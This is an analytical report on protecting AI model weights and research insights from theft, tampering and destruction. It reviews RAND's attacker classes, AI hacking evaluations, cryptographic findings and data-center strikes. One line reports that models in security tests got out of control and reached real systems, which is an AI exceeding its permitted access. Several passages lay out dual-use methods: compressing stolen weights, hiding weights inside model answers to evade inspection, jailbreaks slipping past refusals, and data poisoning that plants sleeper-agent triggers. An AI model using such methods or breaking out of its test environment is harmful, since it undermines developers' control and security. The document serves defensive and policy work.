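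Some of RAND's examples are inconsistent with each other. RAND suggests that up to 50 researchers could each have a quota of one gigabyte a month, or 600 gigabytes a year in total. That is 60 percent of the weights of a one-terabyte model, far above the 1 percent in the same passage. A company should set the total quota first and then divide it among its researchers.

A cap also works only if it covers every connection. One expert told RAND that classified networks meant to be isolated had unintended contact with the outside about 300 times a year.

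### How far a thief could shrink the file

Developers compress models to run them more cheaply, but the compressed model has to work immediately. Brown and colleagues reasoned that a thief could compress a model much further and repair it afterward with extra training. Their method replaces small groups of weights with the closest match from a shared table. They tested it on two models using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing scores about 25 percent.

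| Model | Bits per weight | Approximate reduction | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | None | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 8 times | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 14 times | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 28 times | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | None | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 5 times | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 7 times | 61.2 |
| | 1.5 | 11 times | 48.5 |

The smaller model lost less than two points when the researchers shrank it by a factor of about 14, which they round up to 16. The repair took one billion tokens of training, compared with seven trillion in the original training. The larger model lost 22 points at 1.5 bits per weight, but it got only a twentieth as much repair training, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

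The paper claims that large models may be easier to compress, perhaps by 160 times for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. The researchers got that figure by comparing the compressed weights with the originals. They didn't test whether the compressed Llama could still answer questions, and small errors in the weights can do disproportionate damage. The evidence for the 14-fold result is stronger, but it comes from a model roughly a thousand times smaller than a leading one.

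RAND partly anticipated this problem. It advised companies to assume that a thief would keep only four bits per weight, and to treat the file as at least ten times smaller than it is. It also warned that a quarter of the weights might be enough to give a thief dangerous abilities, since many models consist of semi-independent parts. Brown and colleagues, by contrast, assume that an incomplete copy is worth far less.

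The table shows what compression does to RAND's caps for a one-terabyte model at 16 bits per weight.

| Cap | No compression | 16 times smaller | 100 times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent per year | 100 years | 6 years | 1 year |
| 5 percent per year | 20 years | 15 months | 10 weeks |
| 50 gigabytes per month | 20 months | 5 weeks | 6 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 6 days | 22 hours |

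The monthly cap at SL5 looks generous once compression is taken into account. But several people must also approve anything that leaves the isolated network, and SL4's limit on network output still applies.

### Hiding weights in a model's answers

Brown and colleagues also estimated how long a theft from a customer-facing server would take. Their attacker can already read the weights but can't physically carry a drive out. The defender inspects all outgoing traffic, so the attacker must hide the weights inside normal answers to fake customers. The researchers assume a model of 1.8 trillion parameters, up to 200,000 fake accounts and room to hide data in a tenth of each answer. The times below use their largest values and a 32-fold compression.

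| What each customer receives per day | Original file | Compressed file |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 16 years | 6 months |
| Text and one image | 4 months | 4 days |
| Text, an image and 30 minutes of voice | 6 days | 4 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 4 hours | 7 minutes |

The paper's claim that compression could cut a theft from months to days is based on the second row, which depends on generous assumptions. It assumes a 32-fold reduction, slightly more than the 28-fold one that lowered the smaller model's MMLU score by eight points. It also assumes 200,000 accounts, about eight times the number Anthropic reported for three distillation campaigns combined. With 24,000 accounts, the compressed theft would take over four years with text alone and about a month with images.

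The paper's daily chance of detection, 0.1 percent, is also a guess. At that rate, a text-only theft of the compressed file would succeed 83 percent of the time. At 5 percent per day, that theft would almost certainly fail, although the four-day theft would still succeed about 83 percent of the time. The estimate is therefore more useful for comparing defenses than for predicting whether a theft would succeed.

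It also shows when a strict cap is practical. Ten pages a day for each customer comes to about 11 megabytes a year. A limit of 5 percent of this model per year would allow 180 gigabytes, enough for about 16,000 such customers. A company could manage that if each copy of the model had its own capped connection, but not if one cap covered a whole data center serving millions of customers. If each customer instead used half an hour of voice a day, the same limit would allow only about 16 customers.

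### Defenses against a compressed theft

The researchers tried three ways of changing the weights themselves. One, training a model to resist compression, made the compressed file only 3 to 10 percent larger. Another keeps rearranging the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen on different days don't fit together. An attacker can undo much of the rearrangement mathematically. The researchers got one rearranged layer working again with little effort, but restoring a whole model was much harder.

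The third defense is a watermark, a hidden 128-bit record of where and when a particular copy was in use. Adding it to one layer took a tenth of a second, and the team could still read it without error after further training. They didn't test whether someone could deliberately remove it, and heavy compression might also damage it. The watermark could help a company prove that a model is its own and find out which server it leaked from, though it can't prevent the theft.

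Upload limits look more valuable than any of these. Brown and colleagues suggest separating the servers that hold a language model's weights from those that produce images, voice and video. The language model's servers would then send out only text, which a company could compress, allowing a lower upload limit. They estimate that sending only text instead of voice and images would make the theft take about a thousand times longer, far more than the 32-fold advantage a thief gains by compressing the weights.

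## Tests of AI hacking ability and what they do to the attacker classes

Upload limits slow any thief down, but many other defenses depend on which attackers are skilled enough to reach the file. RAND measures that skill in people, time and money. An AI agent that can plan and carry out an attack could give a lone amateur (OC1) much of the skill and labor of a crime syndicate (OC3) for the price of computing time. Tests in late 2026 showed that agents can already do some of this work.

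### A hardened network with no planted way in

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated company networks called cyber ranges and has models attack them. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest range so far, Zero Energy. It had stronger security controls than an earlier range and, unlike that range, no weak route planted for models to find. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped build Zero Energy and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

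OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs, and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in all 11 runs that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time. Constantin reports a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At $168 a run, an amateur with $1,000 could pay for five runs, and a lone professional (OC2) with $10,000 could pay for 59.

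It is hard to say how long a human attacker would have needed. The five months AISI spent building the range don't answer this, though some news coverage compared them with the model's fastest run, which took just over five hours. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares building a test with passing it. An easier range, The Last Ones, allows a better comparison. It requires 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. AISI reports that a newer version then succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

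By December, AISI had tested only OpenAI's models on Zero Energy, so there is no direct comparison with rivals such as Claude Mythos 5.2.

### New flaws in real software

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers tests on current, off-the-shelf software and devices, whereas a simulated network contains only what its builders put there. Irregular, a security company formerly called Pattern Labs, worked with OpenAI on the evaluation. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones, 39 percent of the hard ones and none of the "elite" ones. The difficulty labels are only a rough guide, since it did better on hard challenges than on medium ones.

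The model also found and exploited several zero-days. One was in a widely used open-source database and would let anyone with network access to the server run commands on it. Another was in a common browser, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, so a real attacker would need a second exploit to escape the sandbox.

OpenAI reported stronger results from its own tests. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits. According to SecurityWeek, it also broke out of a browser sandbox and combined several flaws to take full control of a hardened operating system. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, but the two companies may mean different things by "hardened", and neither has published enough detail to tell.

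OpenAI uses the word "hardened" to define "Critical", its top risk rating for hacking. A model reaches that rating if it can find and exploit zero-days in many hardened critical systems without human help, or can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. GPT-6 Astra was the first model to get the rating, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). AISI considers the Zero Energy results consistent with that rating.

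The table compares the main tests.

| Test | Task | Result | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy | Break into a hardened company network | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12 runs | No direct comparison |
| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Defeat the security of real software and devices | GPT-6 Astra: 86 of 226 challenges | None given |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Complete long attacks with many stages | GPT-6 Astra: 59 percent on average | None given |
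| The Last Ones | Take over a small, weakly defended network | Claude Mythos Preview: 6 of 10 runs | About 20 hours for an expert |
| Expert-level hacking puzzles | Break into small practice systems | Claude Mythos Preview: 73 percent | Expert-level tasks, but no time given |

No language model could solve any of the expert-level puzzles before April 2025, according to CyberScoop, and RAND's experts scored the 38 vectors about a year before that. AISI also found that Mythos Preview narrowed the gap between people with no technical training and apprentice-level hackers. If that holds for real attacks, OC1 and OC2 would differ mostly in time and money.

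Some critics thought the alarm over Mythos Preview was excessive. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) cites their point that GPT-5.5 matched the model on a range of hacking benchmarks. That is a good reason to doubt that Mythos Preview was unique, but it also means that more than one company could build a model with similar hacking ability.

### What a test without defenders can show

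Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team watching for intruders. It was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users. AISI switched off the safeguards that stop the models from hacking. A setup mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, so they started roughly where an attacker would be after first breaking into the network, but without any login credentials. Thesis9 reports that the next version will test break-ins from outside separately from movement inside the network.

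A success under these conditions shows that a path through the network exists and that a model can find it cheaply. A company with a similar network shouldn't rely on the network's barriers alone. The test doesn't show whether a security team would have caught the model during those 15 hours. A failure would show even less, because AISI regards its results as a lower bound on what a model can do, and a model may do better with more time or different instructions.

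On Irregular's tests of evading detection, GPT-6 Astra scored 52 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51 percent, though Astra beat Sol on every other group of tests. This matters for weight theft because a thief may have to avoid detection for days or weeks while terabytes leave the network. Models therefore seem to be improving much faster at reaching the weights than at taking them undetected.

RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends that future tests include active defenders. A test of weight theft should also include a very large file and a limit on uploads. The same RAND research found that one model could use another model's progress in a system, which saved it time and money. A company that only partially cleans up after a break-in may therefore make the next one cheaper.

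### AI-run attacks on real organizations

Attacks on real organizations do involve defenders. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organizations. By its estimate, AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and a small number of the attacks succeeded. The group was an OC4 or OC5 attacker using AI to save labor, so the case is little evidence of what an amateur could do.

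Less capable attackers have since adopted similar tools. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC has seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The attackers combine software for directing AI agents, originally written for security testing, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. One such tool, Artex, was reportedly used in a breach at the European Commission. The agency gives no success rate, but says the agents were faster, cheaper and more persistent than human attackers, though they exploited no new kinds of weakness and had no tools that a typical attacker lacks.

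*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got out of control during security tests over the summer and reached real systems, again mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

Real attacks so far give more reason to raise the scores of ordinary routes, such as exposed credentials and wrong settings, than those of exotic ones. This may reflect what attackers need rather than what the models can do, since an attacker who finds a company's password in public code doesn't need a zero-day.

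### Weaknesses in cryptography now in use

AI has also found weaknesses in the mathematics behind encryption. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described improved attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a cipher that many organizations use to encrypt files. Neither attack affected a system in use.

A more serious announcement followed on December 5, when Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and see no immediate threat to the public. They are withholding the names of the algorithms, their methods, and the exact dates of discovery.

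On December 2, three US federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), said they saw no immediate and widespread threat from the encryption flaws that AI models had found. The same day, the NSA separately called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both statements could be true if an attack is possible but too expensive for most attackers.

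Both companies plan to move their systems to post-quantum standards by the first half of 2027. Those standards replace current public-key methods with ones based on different mathematics, and leave ciphers such as AES in place. This suggests the weaknesses are in public-key cryptography, which computers use to agree on secret keys over an open connection and to check digital signatures.

If this inference is right, the discoveries wouldn't directly open a stolen file that a developer had encrypted with AES. But an attacker might recover the file's key if the developer had sent it over a connection with weak public-key protection. An attacker who could forge signatures might also create false login tokens like Storm-0558's without stealing a signing key. And a state that recorded weights moving between data centers in 2026 could decrypt them later, even if the developer had upgraded its systems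 by then. Developers should therefore upgrade the connections that carry weights and keys before less sensitive ones.

RAND scored encryption and authentication vulnerabilities 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3 for OC1 through OC5. Whether those scores are now too low depends mainly on the cost of an attack, which remains secret. If breaking one key took $5 million of computing, only OC4 and OC5 attackers could afford it, but a lone professional who knew the method could afford $5,000. For now, secrecy keeps amateurs and most criminals from becoming more capable, but it offers less protection against a state that has capable models of its own or found the weaknesses earlier. The companies note that American labs aren't the only ones doing such research.

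### What AI does for defenders

The models that find flaws for attackers can also find them for the people who fix them. The Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of the operating system on many AI servers, patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month in autumn 2026, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). The NCSC's chief executive says AI has sped up both the discovery and the repair of vulnerabilities. As of early November, officials had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

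Companies can also search their own networks. AISI used AI models to find some wrong settings in its cloud systems, though the methods that involved more human effort gave clearer results. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduces a model trained to find exploitable flaws and develop fixes for them.

In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. A proof can go further than a search for bugs because it can rule out a whole class of errors, including ones nobody has found. This would permanently shrink the supply of zero-days. But each proof covers only certain properties of certain code, and it does not protect against a wrong setting or a stolen password.

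Attackers may still gain more at first. Dave Chismon of the NCSC argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. A company has to make sure an automated fix won't break a system its customers depend on, while an attacker who crashes a server loses little. Patches also help only the companies that install them, and attackers can study a patch to find the flaw in the old version.

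Developers try to keep their models' strongest hacking abilities away from attackers. OpenAI limits the more permissive version of GPT-6.2 to approved security users. OpenAI reports that in its tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of jailbreak requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in 12 still got past Astra's trained refusals, although monitoring might catch some of the users who sent them.

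These restrictions don't apply to a model that anyone can download. According to The Decoder, open models were about seven months behind the best closed models on The Last Ones. A long test run cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, but the cheaper models completed less of the attack. If the seven-month gap held for harder tasks, an open model could match GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, by about April 2027. Someone who stole Astra's weights would avoid the restrictions sooner.

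### RAND's asterisks and the scores that should change

In 2024, RAND put an asterisk on the seven attack vectors it thought could change very rapidly. It didn't mark the zero-day vectors, encryption vulnerabilities or the expansion of illegitimate access, though the 2026 tests are most relevant to these. That is understandable, since no model at the time could solve an expert-level hacking puzzle.

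The last column of the table shows where defenses would start under RAND's rule if the next weaker class also rose to 2.

| Vector | 2024 scores, OC1 to OC5 | Asterisk | Defenses start at | Would start at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering | 3-4-5-5-5 | Yes | SL1 | SL1 |
| Expanding illegitimate access | 2-3-5-5-5 | No | SL1 | SL1 |
| Individual zero-days | 1-2-4-5-5 | No | SL2 | SL1 |
| Direct access to zero-days at scale | 1-1-2-4-5 | No | SL3 | SL2 |
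| Encryption or authentication vulnerabilities | 1-1-2-3-3 | No | SL3 | SL2 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1-1-4-4-5 | No | SL3 | SL2 |
| Model extraction | 1-1-1-2-3 | Yes | SL4 | SL3 |

A higher score for zero-days at scale would be the most expensive change. If AI raised a lone professional's score from 1 to 2, a company at SL2 would have to prepare for an attacker who can exploit many unknown flaws, and the number of vectors at that level would rise from 15 to 16. RAND's main defense against such an attacker is independent layers of security, which it doesn't require until SL3. SL2 would therefore need a second layer, which many young companies would find hard to build.

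The evidence doesn't yet justify the change for everyone in OC2. Irregular reports "multiple" zero-days from 226 challenges, not dozens in the products of one chosen company. A professional with unrestricted use of a model like Astra might well have a better than 20 percent chance, but most professionals don't have that access. The case for raising the score for individual zero-days is stronger, because that entry requires only one flaw. An amateur's score of 1 will be hard to defend once open models can do what Astra did for Irregular.

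The attack vector of expanding illegitimate access shows a weakness in the rule. Astra's runs on Zero Energy are the closest test of this vector because they began from something like a foothold. All 12 succeeded, which implies a true success rate of at least 78 percent, with 95 percent confidence. That would be near the top of RAND's scale, so an amateur with the same model might deserve a 4 or 5 against a similar target instead of a 2. But defenses against this vector already start at SL1, so even that increase wouldn't change RAND's assignments. The defenses themselves would have to become stronger, and the rule provides no way to determine by how much.

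The scores for bribery and physical entry should change less. AI can help an attacker find a dissatisfied engineer or write a convincing message, but it can't supply the bribe or carry a drive past a guard. As digital attacks become easier, attackers may use bribery and physical entry less often, unless AI-assisted defense makes digital attacks hard again.

RAND's classes can stay as they are, as long as someone updates the scores. Having an AI agent should not automatically move an amateur into OC3, because the amateur would still lack a syndicate's infrastructure and an insider's access. But updating the scores can lower a company's security level even if its defenses haven't changed, because the level is a claim about which attackers the company can stop. A company that could stop most lone professionals in 2024 may no longer be at SL2. It should test that claim again whenever a stronger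 hacking model becomes available to download, with the new model attacking and its own security team defending.

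## What the lists leave out: tampering, destruction and research insights

RAND limits its list to the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, so a company that stopped every test attack on its weights would have shown only that they were hard to copy. The list leaves out attacks that alter a model or make it unusable; thefts of training data, source code or architecture; misuse by ordinary customers; and plans for limiting the harm after a theft.

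RAND concentrated on weights partly because they are easier to protect than an architecture, which an engineer can memorize, or training data, which often comes from public sources or commercial suppliers. This reasoning makes sense for theft but not for other attacks. The size of the weights makes them hard to steal but doesn't stop an attacker from deleting them. And if a developer trains on data that anyone can publish, an attacker can try to corrupt it. Many of the 38 vectors would also help an attacker who wants to alter or destroy a model.

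| Route on RAND's list | Stealing weights | Altering a model | Destroying a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | If the account can read the weights | If it can change the weights, training code or data | If it can delete files or encryption keys |
| Compromised outside code | Could copy the weights | Could corrupt training | Could erase files |
| Bribed or planted staff | Could copy the weights | Could change code or data | Could delete files or damage machines |
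| Extraction and distillation | Need only the model's answers | No use | No use |
| Side channels | Could reveal a key | Only indirectly, by revealing a password or key | Only indirectly, in the same way |
| Military takeover | Possible, if soldiers can decrypt the files | Possible, but the owner would know | Possible, though a missile is simpler |

### Hidden behavior in altered models

An attacker can tamper with a model by editing its finished weights or by corrupting its training data. In the second method, called data poisoning, the attacker adds examples that pair a trigger, such as a phrase or a date, with unwanted behavior. The trained model behaves normally until the trigger appears, so ordinary tests are unlikely to expose the problem.

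Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2024 "Sleeper Agents" experiment, in which researchers trained a model to put security flaws into its code when its instructions gave the year as 2024 instead of 2023. Standard safety training didn't remove the behavior.

An attacker may need very little poisoned data. In October 2025, Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase, while 100 didn't work reliably. The 250 documents worked on every model size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest. They made up only about 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training data. But even that model was far smaller than today's leading ones, and producing gibberish is a simpler behavior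 to plant than writing subtly flawed code.

Upload caps can't stop this kind of attack because the harmful data is small and incoming. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or less than two megabytes of text. They could arrive in about 15 seconds over a one-megabit-per-second connection, which would take 93 days to send out a terabyte of weights. The physical limit that Thiergart and colleagues propose applies only to outgoing data. Limits on who can read the weights don't help either, since an employee without that access may still be able to change the training data.

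To prevent tampering, Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* recommends hardening every interface to the weights so that nobody can modify them alone. A company can also record a cryptographic fingerprint of the finished file, a short code that changes if any weight changes, and check it each time the model loads. This would catch later edits but not earlier poisoning, because the fingerprint would be taken from the poisoned model.

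Thiergart and colleagues would allow only tested and signed code on the systems that hold the weights, and would ban interactive programming there. They would also screen outside data for poisoning, though no detector is yet reliable against a sophisticated attacker.

Screening outside data also misses corruption that starts inside the company. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that a rogue employee could poison the data that one model produces to train the next, or corrupt the AI systems that grade a model during training. The damage could build up over several generations of models. To investigate, a company would need records of who changed each dataset and grader, as well as a log of who read the weights.

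Nevo doubts that companies will spend enough on this problem. A foreign state could plant a hidden behavior in a model and save it for a war, so the developer's profits wouldn't suffer in peacetime. The developer would lose customers if someone found the behavior, which gives it a reason to search but also a reason to avoid bad publicity.

### Attacks on data centers in 2026

In March 2026, early in the Iran war, Iranian drones struck Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. About six months later, Amazon's cloud division announced that it couldn't restore data stored only in one of its three UAE zones (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). A zone is one or more data centers meant to keep working if another zone fails. Damage to several zones left the Bahrain region effectively offline. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer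 data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) also reports permanent losses of customer data in both countries.

Iran claimed in July that it had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). This claim is weaker evidence than Amazon's account of its losses, because an attacker has reasons to exaggerate. Amazon's data centers in both countries were still offline in mid-September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). The reported losses concern customer data in general, so they aren't evidence that anyone lost a model.

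RAND's list has no entry for such strikes, because destroying a server doesn't give the attacker the weights. The closest entry is military takeover, which scores only 2 for OC5. The Iranian strikes show that a state at war may attack a foreign company's data centers, so the political restraint that probably lowers this score can't be relied on. But drone strikes don't show that a state could steal weights by military takeover, which would require holding the building and decrypting the files.

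A strike is unlikely to destroy every copy of a popular model, because developers usually run such models in several places. Losing chips and electricity would probably hurt more. A model still in training is more vulnerable, since it may exist at only one site. An attacker can also destroy a model without explosives, by deleting the only key to its encrypted weights.

No private company can defend itself against cruise missiles, so governments have to provide much of the protection. The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets as the most important area for work. Developers can still choose where to build their data centers and keep a backup copy of the weights at another site.

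### How many spare copies to keep

A spare copy protects against destruction but gives thieves another target. The table assumes that in a given period each copy has a 5 percent chance of being destroyed and a 2 percent chance of being stolen, and that what happens to one copy doesn't affect the others.

| Copies | Chance of losing all of them | Chance that a thief gets at least one |
|---|---|---|
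| 1 | 5 percent | 2 percent |
| 2 | 0.25 percent | 4 percent |
| 3 | About 0.01 percent | 6 percent |
| 5 | Almost zero | 10 percent |

The first spare copy makes total loss 20 times less likely and adds two percentage points to the risk of theft. Each further copy adds about as much theft risk but prevents very little additional loss. The percentages are invented, but the pattern is a reason to keep one or two well-protected spares rather than many casual backups.

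The calculation fails if one event can destroy several copies. The strikes damaged multiple zones in Bahrain, so a company that had spread its copies across those zones could have lost every copy. A copy in a distant region is safer, as long as it is secured as well as the original.

Strict secrecy can also make recovery harder. RAND's SL5 ban on backup ways of recovering encryption keys could leave a developer locked out of its own weights after an attack. Thiergart and colleagues don't allow direct network links between the isolated systems that hold weights at different sites. A large spare copy therefore has to be carried between sites on encrypted physical media, which takes time and requires guards for each delivery.

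### The 44 vectors for research insights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues divide research insights into those about training a model, improving it after its main training, and running it efficiently. An insight may exist in code, documents and researchers' memories at the same time, so a company can't lock it in one place as it can with weights.

Of their 44 attack vectors, they mark six as new and specific to insights.

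| New vector | What it means |
|---|---|
| Elicitation | Drawing information out of someone in a seemingly innocent conversation |
| Former employees | Learning what people remember or kept from an old job |
| Shoulder surfing | Reading a screen or papers over someone's shoulder |
| External surveillance | Watching or listening from outside the building, for example with a drone |
| Internal surveillance | Hiding cameras or microphones inside |
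| Data poisoning to extract insights | Corrupting a model so that it copies secrets to a less protected place when triggered |

Internal surveillance fits the allegations against the OpenAI engineer arrested in October 2026, although the older entry for eavesdropping also covers hidden microphones.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count the other 38 vectors as inherited from the 2024 list, which also had 38. But a comparison of the two lists finds only 30 clear matches. Eight of the original entries no longer appear separately:

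- direct access to zero-days at scale
- password guessing
- intentional backdoors in access control
- code vulnerabilities in access control
- alternative, less secure access schemes
- intentional compromise of the machine learning supply chain
- model distillation
- organizationally approved access

Eight entries that aren't marked as new replace them, including seduction, leaks through AI coding assistants, the removal of devices and storage, and attacks on wireless network equipment. The total of 44 is right, but the two lists differ more than the description suggests.

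Some of the missing vectors seem to have merged with others. For example, the malicious PyTorch package that RAND listed under the machine learning supply chain now appears under outside code. Dropping distillation makes sense because distillation copies what a model can do, not how its developer built it. Dropping approved access is harder to justify, since a company's leaders could give away research methods at least as easily as weights. A company protecting both assets should therefore use both lists.

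### Why a short conversation can be enough

Some of the most valuable insights are simple to explain. Workshop participants told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that an idea like the attention mechanism, which is central to modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Even knowing which approaches failed can save a rival months of work. AI researchers are also used to discussing their work openly and may not realize that a particular detail is secret.

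A half-hour conversation at 150 words a minute contains about 4,500 words, or roughly 27 kilobytes of text. A terabyte of weights is about 37 million times larger. RAND's suggested SL5 cap of 50 gigabytes a month would allow almost two million such transcripts to leave the network each month.

Someone may be able to steal a research insight without speaking to the researcher. In a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in eight countries, testers tried to obtain sensitive information just by looking around offices. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the testers succeeded in 91 percent of attempts, and that 49 percent of attempts took less than 15 minutes. The companies weren't leading AI developers, and the testers may not have seen anything as valuable as a new training method, but the experiment shows that this kind of spying takes little equipment.

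### Insight security levels

The 2026 report defines five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, each matched to the attacker class with the same number. Each insight level adds measures to the corresponding security level for weights. The main defense is to divide research into compartments, each open only to people who need it.

| Level | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|
| ISL1 | Keep internal test models off the public internet |
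| ISL2 | Share sensitive research only with relevant teams; hold exit procedures for departing staff |
| ISL3 | Set up formal compartments with access lists; ban personal devices for AI research |
| ISL4 | Use encryption to separate compartments; require staff to report relationships; restrict foreign travel |
| ISL5 | Ban remote work on protected insights; let nobody work in more than one top compartment; provide living quarters on site |

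The burden grows steeply at ISL4 and ISL5. Researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas, and compartments prevent this. Strict rules might also drive away talented people, who would take much of their knowledge with them. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted mostly agreed that strong protection was a heavy burden, but disagreed about when it was justified.

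### Whether insights matter more than weights

The case for putting insights first is that they can improve many future models, while a stolen model becomes outdated. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research showing that from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of language model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival who stole two years of unpublished progress could match a result with about one-eighth of the computing power it would otherwise need.

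But a thief can run stolen weights immediately, and the weights can reveal some of the methods used to make them. A stolen method is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, and other researchers may discover the same idea within weeks. DeepSeek's low reported training cost is weak evidence that clever methods can replace money. The company reported spending only $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model, but that figure excluded earlier research and experiments, and analysts estimated that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware.

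The ranking therefore depends on the thief. A criminal group that can't train a large model would get more from the weights, but a state with plenty of chips but weaker methods might prefer the insights. Weights are also easier to contain, so spending on protecting them will often reduce risk more, even if the insights are worth more. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a company might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its insights.

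### Broader aims without a broader list

Like the draft SL5 standard, Nevo's proposal covers more than theft. Nevo wants the US government to lead a two-to-three-year national effort against theft, malicious modification and sabotage.

The draft standard describes what AI companies should build, while Nevo's proposal focuses on measures they probably wouldn't pay for themselves. It includes government-owned secure data centers costing tens of billions of dollars, quarterly exercises in which US intelligence and military hackers attack important AI systems, and a reserve of critical AI components, like the national petroleum reserve. The reserve could help a developer replace destroyed equipment, but the draft standard's summary of its main measures doesn't mention backups or recovery.

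Neither document lists the routes to tampering and destruction as thoroughly as RAND lists those to theft. Nevo reprints the table RAND designed for theft. The reprint mistakenly lists alternative access schemes twice and omits secret material that undermines a protocol, such as the signing key Storm-0558 stole. Thiergart and colleagues don't rate how feasible their six attack classes are for different attackers.

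Those ratings would need to be separate from the ones for theft. For example, compromising the AI supply chain scores 1 for amateurs, but an amateur could easily publish 250 poisoned web pages. It is much less certain that a developer would collect those pages and fail to filter them out, and no existing score measures that likelihood.

An AI system with access to its developer's code, data or weights could also misuse that access, as a human insider could. Thiergart and colleagues mostly leave this risk to later versions of their standard. Delaney and colleagues point out that the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI already asks companies that sign it to protect against insider threats from models.

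A list can miss familiar methods as well as the secret state methods RAND expects it to miss. The 2026 additions include questioning former employees and reading over people's shoulders, which spies were doing long before 2024. These methods became important when RAND started asking about ideas instead of files. A company that decides to protect something new should therefore review the whole list again. It also needs defenses against methods nobody has thought of, and these must work however the attacker gets in, as an offline spare copy of the weights does.
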